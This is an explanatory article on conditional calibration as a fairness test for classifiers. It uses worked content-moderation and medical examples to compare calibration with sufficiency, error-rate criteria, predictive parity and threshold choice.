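# Conditional calibration as a fairness test for classifiers

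## How does a classifier's score become a decision about a person?

Conditional calibration is a test for bias in classifiers. A classifier is a program that estimates which class a case belongs to, such as whether a post is bullying, whether a borrower will default, or whether a patient has a disease. Many classifiers give each case a *score* between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that the case is positive, meaning that the post really is bullying or the borrower really will default. Conditional calibration compares the scores in each group with how often the cases turn out to be positive. It doesn't consider what anyone does with the scores, even though those actions are what affect people. The reason for this omission is the way organisations turn scores into actions.

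The *outcome* is whether a case is in fact positive. Nobody can look this up for bullying, so a label stands in for it, usually a trained reviewer's judgement. A *group* is the part of the population for which someone checks the score, such as a sex, a language community or an ethnic group. In *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of fairness testing at Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) note that the groups could be made up of the people who write posts, the people who read them or the people the bullying targets. In what follows, they are the writers.

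### One post, several thresholds

Suppose someone writes a mocking comment about a classmate and the classifier gives it a score of 0.4. The score has no effect on the comment until a decision system acts on it. The system that Bakalar and colleagues describe uses the same predictions to sort possible harassment for human review and to remove the most obvious cases automatically. Each use needs a *decision threshold*, the score at or above which the system acts. The threshold for automatic removal is higher because no person looks at the post first. If this platform removes posts at 0.8 and sends posts to reviewers from 0.4, the comment stays up for now and joins the review queue.

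A comment's place in the review queue depends on how severe the possible harm is, how fast the comment is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules (Meta, 2024). Only the last of these is the classifier's estimate, so a fast-spreading threat can be reviewed before a higher-scoring post that hardly anyone has read. The reviewer can then judge the comment benign, pass it to a colleague or take it down, according to *QUEST*, a description of Facebook's review queues (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021). Bullying needs human review more than most violations do, because friends and tormentors can use the same words. Meta acknowledges in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that technology has a harder time finding bullying because it is so personal.

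According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a borderline post that the classifier has automatically removed may still go to a reviewer, depending on its type, its number of views and whether its score falls below a third threshold, which is set manually.

Large language models have changed how the score is produced more than they have changed this routine. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to reason through a written policy before giving a verdict. They still compared the probability of a violation with a threshold, which they chose using labelled examples. But the scores bunched at the two extremes. Such a model's written reasoning often determines the answer before the model states it, so the probability of the answer is a poor measure of how doubtful the case was.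 A model's score therefore cannot be assumed to be a reliable probability just because it lies between 0 and 1. The team got more graded scores by sampling several lines of reasoning for each post and combining the results.

### Why the builders often do not know the threshold

The people who build a classifier are often not the ones who act on its scores. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), artificial intelligence teams build general models, integrity teams build more specific ones on top of them, and "a separate system" determines whether to delete a post, demote it or send it to reviewers.

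The people who build a classifier and the people who act on its scores sometimes work for different organisations. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. Outside developers use these results to enforce their own policies, and OpenAI suggests filtering content, routing a request for review or intervening with an account. A developer who uses the scores instead of the flags has to choose a cut-off, and OpenAI's engineers cannot test the model at that cut-off before the developer has chosen it.

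Wikipedia's ORES service similarly gives volunteer programmers the probability that an edit is damaging. *PreCall* (2019) points out that each programmer must choose a threshold that suits the tool they are writing. They can ask the service for a threshold that meets their criteria. In one example from *ORES* (2019), the service returns 0.32 as the threshold that filters out the most edits while still catching at least 75% of the damaging ones. Wikipedia's software repeats the request when the model's version changes.

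Thresholds also change while the model stays the same. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation* reproduces the statement, including his admission that the filters would catch less bad content in exchange for fewer wrongful removals. Other changes are more routine. The operators of *PinSieve* (2026), a system that screens items for low quality, set the threshold to keep the share of bad items that slip through within a target. If the mix of incoming items changes, the same target may require a different threshold. Facebook never had a single threshold, and Makhijani and colleagues used simulations to look for suitable ones across its markets and queues.

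The number of reviewers also affects which scores lead to review. The simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) divides the number of posts moderators can read by the number that arrive, and sends that fraction to review, starting with the highest-ranked posts. Twenty reviewers who each read 50 posts an hour for eight hours get through 8,000. If a million posts arrive that day, they see the top 0.8%. If five of the twenty leave, the rest see only the top 0.6%, so the lowest score that gets a post reviewed rises even though nobody has changed a setting. Social Media Today reports a proportionally similar drop at Meta, whose moderation staff for the European Union fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 later in the year.

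*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) treats performance as depending jointly on the thresholds, the distribution of scores and the review budget. It advises practitioners to check the scores' calibration before they choose any threshold.

### Counting the errors

Once a threshold is set, anyone with labels can count the mistakes. For example, an invented platform has 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and each person has written one post. The classifier gives only three scores, to keep the arithmetic short.

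In group A, 400 posts score 0.1, 300 score 0.4 and 300 score 0.8. In group B, 800 posts score 0.1, 100 score 0.4 and 100 score 0.8. The scores are accurate in both groups, so 10% of the posts that score 0.1 are bullying, as are 40% of those that score 0.4 and 80% of those that score 0.8. Group A therefore has 40 + 120 + 240 = 400 bullying posts, and group B has 80 + 40 + 80 = 200. The *base rate*, the share of a group's cases that are positive, is 40% in group A and 20% in group B.

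With automatic removal at 0.8, and leaving the human reviewers aside, the posts divide as follows.

| | Bullying, removed (true positives) | Harmless, removed (false positives) | Bullying, left up (false negatives) | Harmless, left up (true negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 240 | 60 | 160 | 540 |
| Group B | 80 | 20 | 120 | 780 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless posts that the system removes. The system removes 60 of the 600 harmless posts in group A (10%) and 20 of the 800 in group B (2.5%). The *false negative rate* is the share of bullying posts that the system misses. The system misses 160 of the 400 bullying posts in group A (40%) and 120 of the 200 in group B (60%). The *positive predictive value* is the share of removed posts that were bullying. It is 80% in both groups, with 240 of 300 in group A and 80 of 100 in group B.

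These rates are easy to confuse because the same mistakes look large or small depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put "enforcement precision", the positive predictive value of all removals, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. By the first half of 2026, precision had reached about 91% and 92% respectively, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). According to the 2025 report, less than 0.1% of all content was removed in error. This can be true alongside the precision figures because nearly everything people post is harmless. The base rates of 40% and 20% in the invented example are far higher than a real platform's. Violent and graphic content, a category Meta saw growing, had a prevalence of only about 0.2% on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026.

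Lowering the threshold to 0.4 changes the error rates even though the classifier stays the same. The table now counts every post that the system removes or sends for review. In group A, the false positive rate rises from 10% to 40% and the false negative rate falls from 40% to 10%. In group B, the false positive rate rises from 2.5% to 10% and the false negative rate falls from 60% to 40%. The positive predictive value drops to 60% in both groups.

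### Three families of group criteria

Researchers have proposed many statistical definitions of fairness between groups. The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* sorts the main ones into three families, according to the quantity that has to be equal:

- *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates: the decision system acts on the same share of every group.
- *Equal error rates*, also known as separation or equalized odds, requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group.
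- *Sufficiency* requires the score to have the same meaning in every group: at any given score, each group has the same share of positives.

The invented platform meets only one of these criteria. It fails demographic parity because it removes 30% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's. Its error rates also differ between the groups. It satisfies sufficiency, because a post that scores 0.4 has a 40% chance of being bullying whoever wrote it. When base rates differ between groups, as they do here, an imperfect classifier cannot in general satisfy both sufficiency and equal error rates.

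Demographic parity is the easiest of the three to compute because it needs no labels, but its main weakness is that it therefore ignores which posts are bullying. A flawless classifier would remove 40% of group A's posts and 20% of group B's, so it would fail. To pass, the platform would have to leave up bullying from group A or take down harmless posts from group B. Bakalar and colleagues reject the criterion for moderation on this ground. Their objection is persuasive, because removing equal fractions of posts however much bullying each group produces does not serve the purpose of moderation.

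The criterion makes more sense when there is reason to distrust the outcomes. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, ties it to one of two assumptions. Either the data misrepresent the world, as when past recruiters turned away qualified women, or the data are accurate but the world they describe is unjust. Even then, equal rates can hide unequal treatment. The guide quotes a textbook example in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company passes the test, and the carelessly chosen group later acquires a bad track record.

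People often test for demographic parity by dividing the lowest selection rate by the highest and requiring a result of at least 80%. The invented platform's ratio is 33%. The 80% threshold, known as the "four-fifths rule", comes from American federal employment law, where a lower ratio is preliminary evidence of discrimination but does not settle a case. Fairlearn considers the rule invalid outside that setting.

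Demographic parity and equal error rates are usually computed from decisions, so both need a threshold, and their results change with it. The gap between the two groups' false positive rates is 7.5 percentage points when the platform sets the threshold at 0.8 and 30 points when it sets it at 0.4. Demographic parity can also be defined for the scores themselves, by requiring that, at every possible threshold, the same share of each group scores above it. Fairlearn uses this definition for models that predict a quantity. It is much stricter than requiring equal shares only at the threshold in use.

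Sufficiency needs only scores, outcomes and groups, so a team can check it before anyone has chosen a threshold. *Group Fairness Metrics* and some other guides also apply sufficiency to yes-or-no decisions, comparing groups on positive predictive value and on the corresponding rate for cases the system leaves alone. That comparison needs a threshold and can give a different result from the check on scores. On the invented platform, where scores mean the same thing in both groups, 23% of the posts left up in group A after automatic removal are bullying, against 13% in group B.

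## What does conditional calibration compare?

Conditional calibration compares a score with the fraction of people in a group with that score who turn out to be positive. It requires the two to be equal for every score and in every group. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) give the example that if 100 people in a group have a score of 0.6, we expect 60 of them to be positive.

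Written as a formula, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

for every score s and every group a. Y is the outcome, S is the score, A is the group, and the vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the share of positives among the cases in group a that score s. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, apply the condition only to scores that some member of the group receives. If nobody in a group scores 0.9, there is nothing to check at 0.9.

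The frequency is measured over a set of cases, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier was right about any one of them. For example, a single post either is bullying or isn't, so a score of 0.6 can only be checked against the fraction of posts with that score that are bullying.

### The two-group example

Suppose the invented platform replaces its classifier with one whose possible scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Each group still has 1,000 people, and each person has written one post. If the new classifier is conditionally calibrated, the numbers are as follows.

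| Score | Posts in group A | Of these, bullying | Posts in group B | Of these, bullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 700 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 | 1,000 | 196 |

The base rate is 34% in group A and 19.6% in group B. High scores are also more common in group A, where 300 posts score 0.6 or more, compared with 100 in group B. Conditional calibration allows these differences because it only requires each group's scores to match that group's outcomes.

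The groups need separate checks because errors in one can offset errors in the other. Across both groups, 280 posts score 0.6, so 168 of them should be bullying if the classifier is calibrated. Suppose 132 of group A's 200 posts are bullying (66%) and 36 of group B's 80 (45%). The total is 168, so the classifier looks calibrated at this score to someone who checks both groups together, even though the score is too low for group A and too high for group B.

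In *FairCal*, Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction for face verification, where a classifier estimates the probability that two photographs show the same person. They call a classifier "globally calibrated" if its probabilities are right for the whole population and "fairly calibrated" if they are right within each subgroup. They consider fair calibration more important, arguing that if the same probability is known to mean different things for different ethnic groups, a police officer or judge has a reason to take ethnicity into account when interpreting it.

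### Scores that mean the same thing but are wrong

Sufficiency keeps the comparison between groups and drops the comparison with the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

for every score s and any two groups a and b. Conditional calibration implies sufficiency. If 60% of the posts that score 0.6 are bullying in group A, and 60% are in group B, then the two shares are equal.

Scores can satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated. Suppose that in both groups the bullying rates at the four scores are 5%, 20%, 45% and 80%. Every score is now too high, but sufficiency holds because a post with a given score is equally likely to be bullying in either group. For example, a post that scores 0.6 has a 45% chance in both. Group A has 250 bullying posts, while its scores imply 340, and group B has 127, while its scores imply 196.

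The platform can easily correct this kind of error by replacing 0.1 with 0.05, 0.3 with 0.2, 0.6 with 0.45 and 0.9 with 0.8 for everyone. The new scores are conditionally calibrated. The method works for any score that satisfies sufficiency, because all the groups share a single rate at each old score, and that rate can serve as the new score. If two old scores have the same rate, they merge into one new score, which is still conditionally calibrated. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, describe the difference between the two conditions as "simply one of mapping".

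Whether the missing conversion does harm depends on how people use the score. If the platform chose its threshold by looking at labelled posts, converting the scores doesn't change which posts it removes, because a threshold of 0.6 on the old scale is equivalent to 0.45 on the new one. But if a manager sets the threshold at 0.5 on the old scale, intending to remove only posts that are more likely than not to be bullying, the platform will remove posts that score 0.6, most of which are harmless.

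Some scores aren't meant to be probabilities, and sufficiency is the natural condition to check for them. COMPAS, which estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, rates people from 1 to 10. A score of 7 can't equal a share of positives, so COMPAS can't be conditionally calibrated until someone converts its ratings into probabilities. But anyone with the outcomes can check sufficiency by comparing how often people with the same score reoffend in different groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, did this for 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the rates at each score were about the same.

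Conditional calibration combines sufficiency with calibration in the whole population. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) describes calibration by group as this combination and points out that calibration itself is not a fairness concept. If all groups have the same outcome rate at a given score, the whole population has that rate too, so when the population's rate equals the score, every group's rate does as well.

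### Averages that match

*Group mean calibration* is much less demanding. It requires only that a group's average score equal its base rate, so there is one comparison per group instead of one per score.

Conditional calibration implies this condition too. Group A's average score is

(400 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.3 + 200 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.34.

The base rate is this sum with each score replaced by the share of bullying posts at that score. When the classifier is conditionally calibrated, each share equals its score, so the two sums are equal. Benger and Ligett derive the general version in one line. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains the equivalent result for totals, which is that the scores in a group add up to the group's expected number of positives.

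Two ways the classifier could be miscalibrated for group B show how much the average can reveal. In both, the classifier remains calibrated for group A and group B's scores are the same as before, but group B's outcomes differ.

| Score | Posts in group B | Bullying if calibrated | Bullying if the scores are inflated | Bullying if the errors cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 70 | 35 (5%) | 98 (14%) |
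| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 40 (20%) | 60 (30%) |
| 0.6 | 80 | 48 | 36 (45%) | 28 (35%) |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 16 (80%) | 10 (50%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 196 | 127 | 196 |

When its scores are inflated, the classifier overstates the probability of bullying at every level. Comparing a group's average score with its base rate is enough to detect this. Group B's average score is 19.6% and its base rate is 12.7%, so the scores predict about 50% more bullying posts than there are.

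Sufficiency held when both groups had the inflated rates, but now that only group B has them, it fails as well. A post that scores 0.6 has a 60% chance of being bullying if its writer is in group A and a 45% chance if the writer is in group B. No single conversion table for both groups can fix this. Across the two groups, 156 of the 280 posts at 0.6 are bullying, so the best shared replacement for 0.6 is about 0.56, which is too low for group A and too high for group B.

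A group's average score can equal its base rate even when the scores are miscalibrated, because errors can cancel. In Group B, both are 19.6%. But the classifier underestimates the number of bullying posts at the bottom of the scale by 28 (70 instead of 98) and overestimates the number among the 100 posts that score 0.6 or more by the same amount (66 instead of 38). If the platform removes those 100 posts, it will expect 34 of the removals to be mistakes, but 62 will be.

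The errors at the two ends of the scale don't cancel for the people they affect. People whose harmless posts are removed don't benefit when the classifier is too lenient towards other members of their group. The people targeted by the 28 extra low-scoring posts aren't helped either, because a platform is unlikely to look at a post that scores 0.1.

Shuffling group B's original, calibrated scores at random among its members gives a more extreme case. The average score is still 19.6% and the base rate hasn't changed, so group mean calibration still holds. But the scores now carry no information about which posts are bullying, so a post that scores 0.9 is no more likely to be bullying than one that scores 0.1.

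If a group's average score differs from its base rate by more than chance would explain, the classifier is not conditionally calibrated for that group. Agreement between the two does not establish conditional calibration, because large errors at different scores may offset each other. Finding those errors requires checking each score separately.

Conditional calibration is stronger than both sufficiency and group mean calibration, and neither of those two implies the other. When both groups had bullying rates of 5%, 20%, 45% and 80% at the four scores, sufficiency held but the average scores were wrong. When the errors in group B cancelled out, its average score was right, but sufficiency failed because 60% of group A's posts scored 0.6 were bullying, compared with 35% of group B's.

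A classifier can satisfy both weaker conditions and still fail the strong one. Suppose the bullying rates at the four scores are 8%, 36%, 70% and 60% in both groups. Group A then has 32 + 108 + 140 + 60 = 340 bullying posts, and group B has 56 + 72 + 56 + 12 = 196. Each group's average score equals its base rate, and each score corresponds to the same bullying rate in both groups. But none of the four scores matches its bullying rate, and a post that scores 0.9 is less likely to be bullying than one that scores 0.6.

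### Counting flagged cases is a different comparison

Several software tools offer a measure that sounds almost identical to group mean calibration. Fiddler, a tool for monitoring models, has one called "group benefit", which compares how often a classifier predicts an event in a group with how often the event occurs. Here "predicts" means "flags", so the formula divides the number of flagged cases (true and false positives) by the number of cases that really are positive (true positives and false negatives). A case's score affects the measure only by determining whether the case reaches the threshold for flagging.

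Amazon's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, the documentation for a bias-checking tool, defines a similar measure called "difference in conditional acceptance". It inverts the fraction, dividing observed positives by predicted positives in each group, and then subtracts one group's result from the other's. In Amazon's example, a positive is an accepted loan application. A model recommends loans for 60 middle-aged applicants and 30 applicants of other ages, while the data show 70 and 20 acceptances, respectively. The difference is 70/60 − 20/30 = 0.5, which Amazon treats as a sign of possible bias against the middle-aged applicants.

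On the invented platform, group benefit depends heavily on the threshold. The table gives the number of flagged posts divided by the number of bullying posts.

| Decision threshold | Group A, calibrated | Group B, calibrated | Group B, inflated scores | Group B, cancelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.53 | 2.36 | 1.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

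The two groups' results differ at every threshold, even when the classifier is calibrated for both. At a threshold of 0.6, the platform flags 300 posts in group A, which contains 340 bullying posts, and 100 posts in group B, which contains 196. The measure also misses the errors that cancel out, because they change neither the number of flagged posts nor the number of bullying posts.

At a threshold of 0.6, the inflated scores raise group benefit for group B from 0.51 to 0.79, much closer to group A's 0.88. Someone who judged the platform by group benefit would conclude that it had become fairer to group B, even though the classifier now overstated the probability of bullying in every post by group B's members.

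Suppose everyone in a group of 1,000 scores 0.3, and 300 of them are positive. The score is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 flags nobody, so group benefit is zero and Amazon's ratio would require dividing by zero. Group benefit can also be exactly 1 when every flag is wrong, as it would be for a system that flagged 196 harmless posts in group B and missed all 196 bullying ones.

Flagged counts are useful because they describe what a system does to people and can include decisions that no classifier made. Amazon suggests using its measure where a person can overrule the model, to detect whether the overruling has introduced a bias. The idea predates the software. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that the share of people a test selects from each group should match the share who would succeed. But this is a standard for decisions, and a well-calibrated score will often fail it.

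### One condition under several names

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues complained in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) that research on fairness had produced "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". The names are still inconsistent. These are the main ones for the conditions people most often confuse.

| What has to hold | Names in use |
|---|---|
| At each score, every group's share of positives equals the score | Calibration within groups, calibration by group, group-calibration, well-calibration |
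| At each score, all groups have the same share of positives | Sufficiency, calibration, test fairness, matching conditional frequencies |
| Above a given threshold, all groups have the same share of positives | Predictive parity |
| The same holds both for flagged cases and for cases the system leaves alone | Predictive parity, overall predictive parity, conditional use accuracy equality |

"Calibration" on its own is the least reliable of these names. Garg and colleagues use it for the weaker condition, that groups have equal rates at each score. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto use it in the same sense, where a 7 out of 10 means the same "whoever you are". But Benger and Ligett use "calibrated" for a score that equals the rate. Someone who reads that a model is "calibrated across groups" therefore can't tell whether its scores can be used as probabilities.

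Adding "well" doesn't make clear which condition is meant. Chouldechova calls a score "well-calibrated" when it satisfies the weaker condition, while Garg and colleagues and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) use "well-calibration" for the stronger one. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) uses "good calibration" for the requirement that scores be correct as well as have the same meaning across groups. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) calls the weaker condition "sufficiency" to distinguish it from the stronger one. "Sufficiency" is the clearest term because it doesn't suggest that the scores are correct.

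"Predictive parity" causes more serious misunderstandings, because it usually refers to decisions. Chouldechova defines it as equal positive predictive value at a chosen threshold, and warns that a well-calibrated score can fail it. The calibrated version of the two-group example fails it. At a threshold of 0.6, 70% of group A's flagged posts are bullying (210 of 300), compared with 66% of group B's (66 of 100). The rates differ because a third of group A's flagged posts score 0.9, but only a fifth of group B's do.

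Predictive parity at one threshold does not show that a score is calibrated. *Machine learning fairness notions* includes a hypothetical hiring example in which 60% of the selected women and 60% of the selected men are suitable when the threshold is 0.6. When the threshold is 0.75, the figures are 66% for women and 100% for men.

Some authors use "calibration" and "predictive parity" interchangeably. A footnote in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) gives "predictive parity" as another name for calibration. Souverain and Égré (2024), in *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, use "calibration" for an equal ratio of true positives to predicted positives at identical thresholds, which most others would call predictive parity. Benger and Ligett require equality among unflagged cases as well as flagged ones, and note that some authors require it only among flagged ones.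 The two conditions coincide when a score can take only two values, such as "flag" and "leave alone", which may be how the names became mixed up.

The term "conditional calibration" also has more than one meaning. It fits the test, since calibration has to hold conditional on the group, but some researchers use it for procedures that change scores. Salvador and colleagues use "conditional calibration methods" for techniques that sort cases into sets and recalibrate each set separately, which is a way to repair a classifier that fails the test. In their own method, the sets are clusters of similar images, so it doesn't require data on anyone's ethnicity.

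Moslemi and Milani (2024), in *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration*, use the term in a sense further from the fairness test. They study programs that estimate whether two records refer to the same person or thing. Their "conditional calibration" divides the pairs of records by whether they probably match, then moves the two groups' scores towards a common distribution within each part, to bring the groups' error rates closer together at every threshold. The procedure does not ensure that a score of 0.6 corresponds to a 60% chance of a match, so the adjusted scores can still fail the fairness test called conditional calibration.

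## Why does the result not depend on the decision threshold?

A team can test for conditional calibration before anyone has chosen a decision threshold. The early test is useful because, as a few lines of arithmetic show, a classifier that passes cannot be wrong about the posts above whichever threshold the platform later chooses.

### The proof

Take one group and any threshold t. Suppose that k different scores at or above t occur in the group, s₁ to sₖ, and that n₁ cases have the first score, n₂ have the second and so on. If the classifier is conditionally calibrated, then n₁s₁ of the cases with the first score are positive, as are n₂s₂ of those with the second, apart from chance variation. The share of positives among all the cases above the threshold is therefore

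(n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + nₖsₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ).

This is also the formula for the average score of those cases, so the two are equal whatever t is. The same argument works for the cases below the threshold. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives this proof for a whole population of patients. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, use the version for groups:

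E[Y | S ≥ t, A = a] = E[S | S ≥ t, A = a],

where E stands for the average.

In the calibrated two-group example, the 300 posts in group A that score above 0.5 have an average score of (200 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.9) / 300 = 0.7, and 70% of them are bullying. In group B, the average score is 0.66 and 66% of the posts above the threshold are bullying. If the threshold is 0.2 instead, both figures are 50% in group A and 42% in group B. The figures differ between the groups and change with the threshold, but the average score in each group always matches the share of bullying.

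Group mean calibration guarantees this match only when the platform flags everyone. The table compares the calibrated version of group B with the version in which errors at the bottom of the scale cancel errors at the top.

| Posts flagged in group B | Average score | Bullying if calibrated | Bullying if the errors cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| The 300 that score 0.2 or more | 42% | 42% | 32.7% |
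| The 100 that score 0.5 or more | 66% | 66% | 38% |
| The 20 that score 0.9 or more | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The converse also holds. Suppose the average score above every threshold equals the share of positives above it. At the highest threshold, only cases with the top score remain, so that score must equal the share of positives among them. Lowering the threshold by one step adds the cases with the next score, and the average can still equal the share of positives only if that score is correct too. Repeating this step covers every score. Therefore, no condition weaker than conditional calibration guarantees the match at every threshold.

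The guarantee is useful to anyone who has to limit a particular kind of error. Suppose the operator of a chatbot wants at most 5% of the prompts it lets through to be harmful. If the scores are calibrated, the operator can let through everything that scores below 0.05, because the share of harmful prompts among them equals their average score. The proof does not apply to uncalibrated scores, even if they are described as probabilities. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested this idea on fast decision models whose makers advertise their scores as calibrated probabilities. One model's scores were off by about 3 percentage points on average for one set of moderation data, and by 29 points when it judged whether scientific documents were relevant to a query. Simple ways of choosing the threshold, including taking the scores at face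 value, exceeded the chosen limit in roughly half of the settings.

### Error rates change with the threshold

Error rates, by contrast, change with the threshold, as they did for the platform's first classifier. These are the rates in the calibrated two-group example.

| Decision threshold | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Gap | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B | Gap |
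|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45.5% | 21.6% | 24 points | 11.8% | 35.7% | 24 points |
| 0.5 | 13.6% | 4.2% | 9 points | 38.2% | 66.3% | 28 points |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 1 point | 73.5% | 90.8% | 17 points |

At a threshold of 0.5, the platform removes 90 of group A's 660 harmless posts and 34 of group B's 804. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 also removes the posts that score 0.3, of which 210 are harmless in group A and 140 in group B. The gap in false positive rates grows from 9 to 24 percentage points, while the difference between scores and outcomes stays at zero in both groups.

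With the same classifier and the same people, an auditor would find a large disparity in false positive rates at a threshold of 0.2 and almost none at 0.7. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 narrows the gap in false positive rates but widens the gap in false negative rates.

Researchers nevertheless use threshold-based measures most often. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 fairness metrics in the literature on clinical prediction. Of the 48 that measure model performance, 26 need a threshold and only 5 are based on calibration. The paper calls this an over-reliance on thresholds, which may differ between groups of patients and between clinics. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* had to choose a risk threshold, 5%, to compute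 error rates, but could check calibration across the whole range of risk.

Unequal error rates are also easy to misread. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a model with acceptable calibration for both sexes. At the model's fixed threshold, the false positive rate was 20% for women and 51% for men. Its developers concluded that it tends to over-flag men. But if the probabilities are right for both sexes, a man and a woman at the threshold run the same risk. The model was worse at telling high-risk from low-risk people among men, which could explain the difference in false positive rates, as could a higher base rate among men.

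### The threshold that costs least

Whoever chooses a threshold has to decide how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. The *cost ratio*, c, is the number of false positives they judge to be as bad as one false negative. "Cost" here means harm of any kind, not only money.

Let a false positive cost 1 and a false negative cost c, and take a case whose probability of being positive is p. Acting on it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is 1 − p. Leaving it alone is a mistake with probability p, which gives an expected cost of cp. Acting is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ cp, which rearranges to

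p ≥ 1 / (1 + c).

If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 50%. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, the best threshold is 20%. Bakalar and colleagues imagine a spam filter for which a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, so c is 0.1 and the filter should act only when the probability of spam is above 91%.

The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because p already takes it into account. A post from a group that bullies more may be more likely to be bullying, but once we know the probability is 30%, the base rate adds no information. The spread of scores doesn't appear either, because it affects only the number of cases at each probability. If 200 posts share the same p, the expected loss is 200(1 − p) from removing them and 200cp from leaving them up, so the 200 cancels when we compare the two.

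The two-group example confirms this. For c = 4, the table gives the total loss from removing every post at or above a given score.

| Lowest score removed | Group A: false positives + 4 × false negatives | Group B: false positives + 4 × false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (everything) | 660 + 0 = 660 | 804 + 0 = 804 |
| 0.3 | 300 + 160 = 460 | 174 + 280 = 454 |
| 0.6 | 90 + 520 = 610 | 34 + 520 = 554 |
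| 0.9 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 | 2 + 712 = 714 |

The policy with the lowest loss in both groups is to remove everything that scores 0.3 or more, as expected from the 20% threshold, even though the groups' base rates differ. Reich and Vijaykumar also conclude that someone who wants to minimise this loss and has conditionally calibrated scores gains nothing from knowing a person's group, because the best cut-off is the same for each group.

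*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a more general formula for the threshold that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. For a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial, the threshold is the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice what detention costs, the judge should detain people whose probability of offending is at least 50%.

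### The cancer example

Bakalar and colleagues illustrate the threshold with an invented cancer that affects 26% of a doctor's female patients and 22% of the male ones. The doctor can sort patients into four levels of risk but can't tell who within a level has cancer. An untreated cancer is judged four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, so the doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 20%.

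| Risk of cancer | Women | Women with cancer | Men | Men with cancer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | Don't treat |
| One in six | 6 | 1 | 12 | 2 | Don't treat |
| 25% | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Treat |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 6 | 3 | Treat |

The doctor misses 2 of the 9 women with cancer (22%) and 3 of the 7 men with cancer (43%), using the same rule for both sexes. A larger share of the men's cancers go untreated because a larger share occur in men whose risk is low. No other rule based on these risk levels would do less harm to either sex, but someone who checked only error rates could wrongly conclude that the men get worse care.

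Suppose the doctor tried to equalise the false negative rates by no longer treating women whose risk is 25%. The doctor would then miss 4 of the 9 women with cancer, or 44%, almost exactly the men's rate. Six women would avoid unnecessary chemotherapy, but two would have an untreated cancer. At the agreed ratio, two untreated cancers are as bad as eight unnecessary treatments, so the change would do more harm than it prevents. Nothing would change for the men. If the doctor instead treated the 12 men whose risk is one in six, the doctor would catch two more cancers but give ten men unnecessary chemotherapy, which would also do more harm than it prevents.

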